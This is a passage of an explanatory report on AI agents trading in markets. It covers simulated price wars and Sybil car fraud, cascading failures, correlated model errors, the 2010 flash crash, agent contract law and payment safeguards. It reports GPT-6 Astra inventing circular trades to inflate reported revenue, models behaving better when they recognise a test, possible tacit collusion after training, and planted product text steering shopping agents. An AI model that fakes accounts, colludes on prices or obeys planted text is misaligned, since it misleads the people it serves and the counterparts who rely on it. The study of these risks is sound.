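| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |
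| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |

The Gemini and GPT firms cut their prices below $1 until most of them had failed, and the survivors then charged more than three times their cost. The percentages come from three runs with each model, or 15 firms.

Selling below cost can be a reasonable gamble for a single firm, though Karten and colleagues treat the price wars as a failure of the agents to regulate themselves. A survivor that kept all 30 customers at $3.42 would make about $71 a day, while a firm that shared the market at $1.94 would make less than $4. Even a one-in-five chance of being the survivor is therefore worth more on average than sharing the market. As with staking half of one's capital on a pallet, the average gain is attractive but the usual result is ruin. The experiment doesn't show whether the models reasoned this way or just matched each other's price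 cuts.

Bankruptcies became more common when customers compared more firms' prices. Karten and colleagues prompted some firms to act as "stabilizing firms", which had to keep their price above cost whatever their rivals did. When each customer looked at only one firm, having three stabilizing firms out of five kept bankruptcies at or below 20% with every model. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms still failed. When customers compared all five, over 65% failed with every model, even if all five had the stabilizing prompt.

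A price floor can do little in that last case, because the cheapest firm gets every customer and the other four pay overheads while selling nothing. Differences in location, delivery and quality give real shops some protection, but the simulation leaves out these differences. Very careful shopping agents could leave a market with one seller, though careless ones may help sellers keep prices high.

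The simulation also makes it unusually easy to go bankrupt. Its profit formula deducts 5% of each firm's cash every day. A firm that bought and sold nothing would run out of money after about 51 days, compared with 250 if it paid only overheads. The results are therefore better evidence of how models differ under the same pressure than of how often real shops would fail.

### One dishonest seller with many names

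In the second market that Karten and colleagues built, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A perfect car was worth $50,000 to a buyer and a poor one $5,000. One dishonest principal controlled three, six or nine of the sellers, a tactic known as a *Sybil attack*. The principal sold only poor cars and described them as better, using a different writing style for each false seller. A buyer who paid $30,000 for a supposedly good car and received a poor one lost $25,000.

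Buyers rated each seller after a purchase, and a seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. If a false seller's reputation fell below 30%, the dishonest principal closed that seller and opened another with a new name and a starting reputation of 80%. Later buyers then couldn't see the bad reviews that would normally have warned them.

The buyers resisted the fraud fairly well. With three false sellers, it took less than 5% of the sellers' revenue. With nine, three quarters of all the sellers, it took 10% to 17%. Buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash did somewhat better than those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

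Buyers also bid less often when there were more false sellers, falling from about ten bids a round with three false sellers to six with nine. Some of this drop was inevitable, since only three sellers still had honest listings, but a buyer who refuses a good car out of suspicion also loses a worthwhile trade.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while false sellers averaged 40% to 50%. Buyers could see this gap but didn't use it consistently. In markets with six false sellers, a prompt telling buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's reputation cut the false sellers' share of revenue by about 30%. On average, buyers went from losing heavily to almost breaking even, so they would still have done slightly better by not trading.

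### What training changed, and what it rewarded

Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by trial and error in both markets. They made each market harder as the model improved, with fewer stabilizing firms in one and more false sellers in the other. In The Crash, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. The survival rate of untrained competitors in the same market also rose, from zero to 68%, because the trained firms no longer followed price cuts.

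Training had less effect on car buyers. The model recognized 88% of dishonest sellers before training and 92% after. It still bought from dishonest sellers 11% of the time, and from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time.

On a combined score from 0 to 1, the trained model got 0.79, up from 0.47 before training. The next best of the 20 models was Hermes 3 405B, with 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 0.60 and GPT-5.4 got 0.38. Karten and colleagues conclude that training can make models better for a market, but making them larger doesn't. Size was a poor predictor of the scores. For example, Mistral 7B beat the much larger Gemma 3 27B. It is less surprising that the trained model came first, because it had practiced in the markets that produced the score, against opponents that never adapted.

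The score also leaves out most of what matters to buyers in The Crash, because its "welfare" part measures how many firms survive, not what customers pay. Prices in the trained market settled near $2, about 50% above the $1.33 at which five firms could cover their costs. A firm that never follows a price cut is hard to distinguish from one that is tacitly colluding, and training agents to prevent price wars could teach them to keep prices high.

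### When one bankruptcy causes another

A bankrupt firm also leaves its debts unpaid. Suppose a café owes its roaster $10,000 and can pay nothing. If the roaster has $8,000 of capital (what it owns minus what it owes), it fails too, but is only $2,000 short. The importer that supplied the roaster loses that $2,000 and survives. If every firm along the chain had only $1,000 of capital, the roaster would be $9,000 short, the importer $8,000 short, and so on, until the café's debt had wiped out ten firms. Legal fees and hurried sales of stock would make the chain longer.

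*Business fluctuations in a credit-network economy* (2010) simulated 250 firms that sold to consumers, 250 suppliers and 250 banks. When a firm failed, its suppliers lost what it owed them and became more likely to fail, and banks could fail when firms and suppliers didn't repay their loans. The model had no AI agents, and credit was enough to spread the losses. An agent that stakes too much of its capital makes such a chain of failures more dangerous because it has less left to absorb a loss.

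In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of the small businesses in a simulated supply chain, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. Ordinary failures to coordinate were enough to make a business lose money. Later phases tested whether agents under financial pressure would turn to harmful ways of making money, including crime, and whether browser agents would complete illegal purchases if the web page hid what was being bought.

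One common failure of coordination is the *bullwhip effect*. If a shop sells ten more cans of cola than usual, it might order 15 more to rebuild its stock. The wholesaler then orders about 22 more, and the factory makes about 34 more. If the ten extra sales were a one-off, all three have tied up money in surplus cola. This can happen even when nobody lies or bargains badly and each business reacts sensibly to the orders it can see. Sharing the shop's sales figures with the wholesaler and the factory reduces the problem.

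False accounts can hide how weak a firm is. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. When the agents came under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated revenue or profit. If three firms sell the same bags of coffee to each other for $1,000, each can report $1,000 in sales although none has gained a customer. A supplier that gives one of them credit because of those sales could lose the money. The trades could go ahead only if other agents agreed, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused. Sonnet and Astra still earned by far the most, so an agent didn't need false sales to do well in this test.

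### Copies that make the same mistake

The reseller might try to reduce its risk by hiring ten agents and giving each 5% of its capital to spend on a different pallet, though it would still be staking half its capital every round. If the pallets succeed or fail independently, its capital grows by about 8.9% a round. If all ten succeed or fail together, they again amount to one large bet, and its capital shrinks by 3.3% a round.

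Agents built on the same model are likely to fail together more often than agents built on different ones. They share the same learned numbers, so a misleading listing that persuades one copy that a pallet is sound will probably persuade the others. A seller who finds the right wording can use it on all of them. An update from the company behind the model can also give all the copies a new fault on the same day.

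Statisticians can describe how much this matters. Suppose each agent's estimate of a pallet's value has a typical error of σ, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n estimates is then:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the agents' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging the estimates of 100 agents reduces the error to a tenth of σ, the typical error of a single agent. If the correlation ρ is 0.3, averaging reduces the error only to 55% of σ, and adding a million more agents would barely reduce it further. A firm that asks 100 copies of one model for a second opinion may therefore learn much less than it expects.

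In Lee's pricing experiments, all the Gemini agents opened at one price and all the Claude agents at another. The Crash also ended differently depending on which model all five firms used. Using models from different companies helps, but perhaps not enough. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one leaderboard, two language models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

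Copies of a model don't always act alike, however. Their principals give them different budgets, goals and private information. Imas and colleagues studied used-car negotiations between agents and found that the text of the instructions explained most of the differences in results. Instructions can also make agents act more alike. In *Can Large Language Models Trade*, Lopez Lira had language models trade one stock in a simulated market and found that they followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Whether bubbles formed depended on the mix of agents. If thousands of people tell their agents to buy whatever is rising, the agents could inflate a bubble together even if they run on different models.

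### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, a US fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts, then began selling them to one another rather than holding them. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

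The fund company's program counted all this as trading and sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If the high-speed programs doubled the count by passing contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 1,800, even though no new buyer had arrived. US share indexes fell by 5% to 6% within minutes. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the indexes recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen.

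The crash shows that programs can do great damage together even when each works as its designers intended. It also shows the danger of an order with no price limit, though people chose to use one. It is poor evidence about agents that share a language model, because different firms wrote the programs separately and the programs followed fixed rules. The high-speed programs did have a similar weakness, since they were all designed to hold very little stock, but this was because their owners had chosen similar strategies.

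Karten and colleagues describe the price war in The Crash as a language-model version of this event, but the two are only loosely similar. In 2010, sellers couldn't find enough buyers for a few minutes, and prices recovered once they did. The sellers in The Crash always had buyers but went out of business permanently.

### Are agent markets more fragile than human ones?

*Virtual Agent Economies* warns that markets of AI agents could put the whole economy at risk. It attributes this risk partly to how fast agents trade and partly to how *permeable* their markets are, meaning how easily money and losses pass between them and the rest of the economy. A market in which agents trade play money can collapse without hurting anyone, but the paper predicts that agent markets will develop without planning and with few barriers around them. Many agents built on the same model could also make the same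 bad trade at once, which adds to the danger.

The usual reply is that agents can also correct mistakes faster. People produced bubbles, bank runs and the bullwhip effect before they had computers, and human panics have lasted for months, while the flash crash was over within the hour. AI agents have also done well in the Beer Game, a classroom supply-chain exercise in which players usually create a bullwhip effect. With the best set-up, the agents' total costs were up to 80% lower than those of human teams. But results varied widely between runs, and some runs were very expensive, so agents could do better than people on most days and still do worse on the days that cause bankruptcies.

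Correcting a price quickly also requires traders who disagree with the crowd and still have money. If most agents run on the same model and it values a share at zero, few of them will buy it. If the others have already staked most of their capital, they can't buy much either, so faster trading only makes the price fall sooner.

Circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a sharp fall, have a mixed record. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have helped. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before the halt. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days.

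A circuit breaker also needs somebody with the power to stop everyone. A stock exchange has that power, but nobody can freeze prices across separate online shops or reverse payments that agents have made with x402. And a pause helps only if something changes during it. Someone may start buying if a person looks at the market or an agent with different information returns to it, but if the same copies return with the same data, they will probably keep selling.

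The danger looks greatest where most agents share a model, owe each other money and keep little capital in reserve. The evidence doesn't show that agent markets are more fragile in general. Few markets outside finance meet all three conditions yet, and the total that agents pay is still so small that a chain of failures among them would be unlikely to spread far. That protection will weaken as principals give their agents more money, especially if the agents can borrow.

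## Who bears the loss, and what can limit it

If the student's agent pays $115 for a monitor that is worth $100 to the student, the student usually bears the $15 loss, even though no person reviewed the deal. The student might have a claim against the dealer or the company that provided the agent, but hardly anyone would sue over $15, so preventing the loss matters more.

Some safeguards have better evidence behind them than others. Researchers have tested warnings, instructions to check prices and, on a small scale, signed payment mandates. The case for spending limits, escrow, reversible payment and verified identity rests mostly on arithmetic and on experience with human shoppers.

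### How a program binds its principal

Under section 14 of the US *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), two programs can form a contract between the people or firms that use them, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or agreed (Minnesota Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*). The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule that also applies in New York.

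Section 14 settles only whether programs can make a contract. Ordinary law determines the contract's terms and whether a court can undo it, for example for fraud. Section 10 protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. A student who accidentally orders ten monitors from a dealer's program may therefore be able to cancel the order. If the student's agent makes the same mistake, section 10 probably doesn't help, because it covers errors that individuals make themselves.

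In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. It covers programs whose output can vary, as a language model's does. Under article 7, the parties can agree in advance how to decide whose action it is when a program acts. If they haven't, the action counts as that of the person who used the program to take it, even if the result was unexpected. The official guide published with the law (UNCITRAL, 2025) suggests looking at who deployed the program, who controlled it and who benefited. By those tests, the buyer of the monitor is the student, not the company that runs the model.

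The Model Law doesn't affect any claim the student may have against that company. It also includes an optional rule on unexpected actions, article 8. A counterpart can't rely on what a program did if both of these are true:

- The program's principal could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The counterpart knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it.

Suppose a fault makes the dealer's agent sell monitors for $8 instead of $80. The dealer had no reason to expect this, and anyone who knows what monitors cost should realize that, so a buyer couldn't insist on the $8 price. The student whose agent pays $115 has a weaker case because the dealer doesn't know about the $100 limit and $115 isn't an absurd price, so the sale stands. The student would have a stronger case if the agent had told the dealer about the limit and then paid $115 anyway, or if the dealer had planted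 text to make the agent overpay.

According to the guide, what a principal could reasonably have expected may depend on what information they had about the program. If a provider warns every customer that its agent sometimes ignores spending limits, a counterpart can argue that the customer should have expected it. The condition about reasonable expectations may therefore give people less protection from a fault once it is well known.

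It is also hard to say what a counterpart should have known if nobody at the firm saw the deal. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on this but left it to judges, who disagreed about a similar question in the *Quoine* case. And article 8 applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, so a shop could write into its terms that every order from an agent is final. Firms that trade with each other can negotiate better terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting terms for these firms in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

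### Who should pay for an agent's mistake

Suppose a fault in a shopping agent costs its user $30 in one of every 100 purchases, or 30 cents per purchase on average. If the agent makes a million purchases a year, the fault costs users $300,000 a year. The provider could remove it for $100,000.

The Model Law starts from the principle that the party using a program bears the risk of what the program does. That gives the student a reason to state limits clearly and choose a careful agent. But no user will pay $100,000 to save 30 cents a purchase, and most won't know that the fault exists. In Project Deal, the people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their worse prices. If users don't notice the fault, the provider won't lose customers over it and has little reason to repair it.

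If the provider had to cover the losses, it would save $200,000 in the first year by making the repair. It also sees far more deals than any user, and it can spread a rare, large loss across all its customers. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

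But users would then have less reason to be careful, and some would lie. A student who regretted buying a monitor could claim the agent misunderstood. The provider might raise its fees or make its agent so cautious that it turned down good deals. It may also be unclear who the provider is if one company trains the model and another builds the shopping app.

A third possibility is to make a counterpart that knew of the error bear the loss. A dealer that had to return what it gained from such an error would have no reason to exploit it, and could prevent the loss by pointing it out. However, the student would have to prove what the dealer knew. If a dealer gains $20 by overcharging an agent and has to repay it one time in five, it still keeps $16 on average. Overcharging would stop being profitable only if the dealer had to pay at least $100 each time it was caught.

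A rule that covers only what the dealer knew rewards dealers that avoid finding out. If the rule also covers what they should have known, honest dealers have to worry that a buyer will later call an ordinary bad bargain an error. Neither version helps with losses the dealer couldn't have foreseen, such as a monitor that doesn't work with a laptop nobody mentioned.

A combination looks better than any one of these rules. The counterpart would give up what it gained from an error that it knew about or could easily have seen. The provider would pay if its software broke a limit that the user had clearly recorded, because such a breach would be hard to dispute. The user would bear the rest, including losses from bad luck and vague instructions. The provider of the agent that paid $115 would owe the student $15 if the student had recorded the $100 limit. The student who never mentioned the laptop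 would pay for the adapter, even though a better agent would have asked.

### Testing against stronger and dishonest counterparts

A firm can find many of an agent's faults by testing it before it handles real money. The test should include counterparts that bargain better than the agent, and others that lie, hide defects or plant instructions. At least one counterpart should change its approach after each failure. Some negotiations should have no price that suits both sides, to show whether the agent walks away. Others should offer a clear gain, because otherwise an agent that refused every deal would get a perfect score.

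Small tests can miss rare faults. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, o3 bought over budget 2.73% of the time. A firm that ran 50 independent tests on an agent with that fault would have a one-in-four chance of seeing no overspending. With 200 tests, the chance falls to about 0.4%. Even 300 tests without overspending show only that the true rate is probably below 1%.

Testing can prevent losses that follow a pattern, such as revealing the budget whenever a seller asks for it. It misses tricks that nobody thought to try, and the firm has to repeat it whenever the provider updates the model. Some models behave better when they recognize a test. Testing doesn't block any deals by itself, but a firm that rejects any agent that commits even one breach may end up with an overly cautious one that misses good trades. Experiments have measured how often agents fail, but not how much money a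 firm saves by testing them first.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's payment protocol, AP2, records what a user has authorized in signed mandates. In version 0.2, from April 2026, a purchase that the agent makes while the student is away works like this:

1. The agent drafts two *open mandates*, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They contain limits, such as one monitor, at most $100, from any of three named shops.
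2. A trusted screen, which a language model may not control, shows the limits to the student. If the student approves, the software signs both mandates. They name the agent's digital key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The student leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
4. The agent signs two *closed mandates* for exactly that cart and that amount. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's record, so they don't work for a different cart.
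5. The shop checks the purchase against the student's limits. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against them and releases a credential for paying.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential matches the cart and takes the payment. The agent then receives receipts for the purchase and the payment.

If the monitor costs $115, step 5 fails and the shop gets no money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary deterministic software to make these checks, so a cleverly worded message can't override the limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* also allows a limit on the total budget for repeated purchases.

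Payment mandates stop overspending and payments to the wrong shop, but not a bad choice within the limits. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, planted text in product descriptions, and the shopping agent ranked the product with the planted text first in all ten trials while the mandates stayed valid. The test was small and used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 of AP2 and also concluded that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that AP2 doesn't specify whether the product on the page matches the one that arrives.

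The record may be most useful in a dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that one of the first questions is whether the agent stayed within the authority its user gave it. A signed limit of $100 shows that the agent had no authority to buy a $115 monitor. The answer is less clear if the user left the agent some discretion, for example by asking it to place a weekly grocery order.

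The people who settle the dispute also need to see the record, but a bank may see only what the agent spent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way to share what the user authorized. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards that replace passwords, is developing specifications based partly on AP2. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system.

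A strict payment mandate also blocks some good deals. If a better monitor costs $105 and is worth $130 to the student, a $100 limit rules out a gain of $25. The agent can't use the mandate at a shop that doesn't support the protocol.

### Spending limits outside the model

A firm can also set limits in its own payment software. Suppose the software rejects any deal above $200 and stops the agent after 40 deals until a person has reviewed them. Before the review, the agent can spend at most:

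40 × $200 = $8,000

This holds whether the agent miscalculates, forgets its instructions or follows planted instructions. A $500 limit of this kind would have blocked the $900 iPhone purchase in Stanford HAI's example. *AI shopping tools add another privacy check for Finger Lakes holiday shoppers* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general has urged shoppers to limit what AI assistants can access and buy.

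The $8,000 cap doesn't stop the agent from overpaying within that limit. If the agent pays $200 each time for goods worth $150, the firm loses $2,000 before anyone reviews the deals. If the goods are worthless, the firm loses the whole $8,000. The agent might make all 40 deals within a minute. If the reviewer then approves them without reading them, the next 40 can bring the total loss to $16,000.

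How well a cap limits losses also depends on what the software counts toward it. According to the documentation of the payment service Dakota, each new payee raises the total an agent can spend if payees have separate budgets and there is no overall cap. At $500 per payee, an agent can spend $5,000 across ten payees and $10,000 across twenty. Dakota therefore requires an overall cap when a customer adds a payee. It also counts scheduled payments before they go out, so an agent with a $1,000 cap and $700 of payments due in the same period has $300 left to spend.

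An agent can also lose money without spending any. A spending limit won't stop a sales agent from selling at a loss, so the agent needs a minimum price. The limit also won't stop an agent from promising to pay for any damage its goods cause, so the firm needs a separate rule to block such terms.

Whether a spending limit is worth the deals it blocks depends on how often good purchases exceed it. Suppose a firm sets a limit of $200, and one purchase in 50 exceeds it but would bring the firm a gain of $60. Blocking these purchases costs the firm an average of $1.20 across all purchases. If the limit also stops one purchase in 1,000 that would waste $5,000, it saves an average of $5 per purchase and is clearly worth having. A firm can estimate these figures from its own records, and it can still make the good deals if a person reviews each one that is blocked.

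### Checks before the agent signs

A spending limit can't stop an agent from accepting a bad price within the limit, but a check just before the agent commits sometimes can. The firm might check that the deal would be profitable, require three quotes or compare the price with recent sales. Comparing prices would stop the student's agent from paying $95 for a monitor that another shop sells for $70, but it wouldn't reveal that the screen flickers.

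The warnings in *Thinking Out Loud* and the price-checking prompt that Karten and colleagues gave to car buyers lend some support to checks of this kind. Both depended on the agent acting on what it was told, whereas payment software can enforce a three-quote rule.

A person can also do the checking. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many shoppers still want to make the final click themselves. AP2 has a mode in which the user approves the exact cart and payment.

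Suppose the student's time is worth $20 an hour, so a one-minute review costs 33 cents. If 2% of purchases would lose $30 and the student catches half of those, each review saves 30 cents on average, slightly less than it costs. Reviewing large or unusual purchases may still be worthwhile. Reviews save much less if the student gets used to approving everything.

Waiting for the student's approval can lose a deal, for example if the last monitor sells while the student is asleep. Approval also makes it harder to complain later, because a student who approved a $115 cart can hardly claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

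### Escrow and reversible payment

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered. This protects the student if the monitor never arrives, or if it arrives broken and there is time to inspect it before the money is released. It doesn't help if the price was too high or the monitor fails a month later.

Suppose 5% of unfamiliar sellers take the money and send nothing. A student who pays $80 in advance loses $4 on average, so it is worth paying a $2 fee for escrow. If a dealer fails to deliver only 0.5% of the time, the expected loss is 40 cents, so the fee isn't worth paying. The fee rules out any sale that would benefit the buyer and seller by less than $2 in total, and the dealer has to wait for the money. Escrow therefore suits large purchases from strangers much better than a five-cent data lookup. Escrow also requires someone to decide whether the seller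 delivered, and buyers can lie about that.

A reversible payment reaches the seller right away, but the buyer may be able to take it back. US law limits what consumers lose through unauthorized debits, generally to $50 if they report a stolen card within two business days. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* notes that a bank can't impose greater liability by contract.

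The law may treat an agent's mistaken payment as authorized, though. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), US law presumes that a debit is authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Goodwin thinks the credit card rules arguably lead to the same result, but they let a cardholder dispute a purchase of goods, for example if the goods never arrive. Neither set of rules is likely to help a student who paid $115 for a monitor that works. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) also found it uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to payments by agents.

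Britain may have a similar gap. Banks there must refund many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but the rules assume that the fraudster deceived a person. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) warns that if a fraudster deceives an agent instead, the payment may still count as authorized, and the consumer or the payment company could bear the loss.

Easier refunds would protect buyers but shift some losses to sellers. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* warns that shoppers may falsely claim that their agent "went rogue", and notes that American Express's promise to protect cardholders doesn't settle which losses the merchant has to absorb. Worldpay sells payment services to merchants, so it has an interest in stressing these risks. Suppose 2% of agent orders lead to a false claim that costs the seller $80, an average of $1.60 per agent order. A dealer that earns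 $20 on each monitor can afford this, but a shop that earns $1 per order would do better to turn agents away.

### Verified identity

Refunds and lawsuits are much easier if the student can identify the seller. Payment companies are working on ways to verify who is behind an agent. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are developing a shared "know-your-agent" protocol with Ant International, a Singapore-based payment company. *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a new version of Visa's wallet for agents. It is too early to know how much fraud these efforts prevent.

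Verifying sellers' identities would make it harder for a dishonest seller to escape bad reviews by reopening under a new name, as the false car sellers did in the simulation by Karten and colleagues. The verification has to identify a person or firm, because a digital key might prove that the student is dealing with the same program as last week without revealing who would pay if something went wrong. A seller with a verified identity can still lie about a monitor or charge too much for it.

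Some shops that now block automated visitors might accept verified agents, which would lead to more deals. But strict checks could shut out honest sellers who lack the right documents and buyers who want to keep a purchase private. Verification could also make exploitation easier. If a credential reveals which model the student's agent uses, the dealer's software can look up how that model bargains and quote $97 only to students with weak agents. A safer credential would confirm that the agent acts for a real principal who can pay, without revealing the model or the budget.
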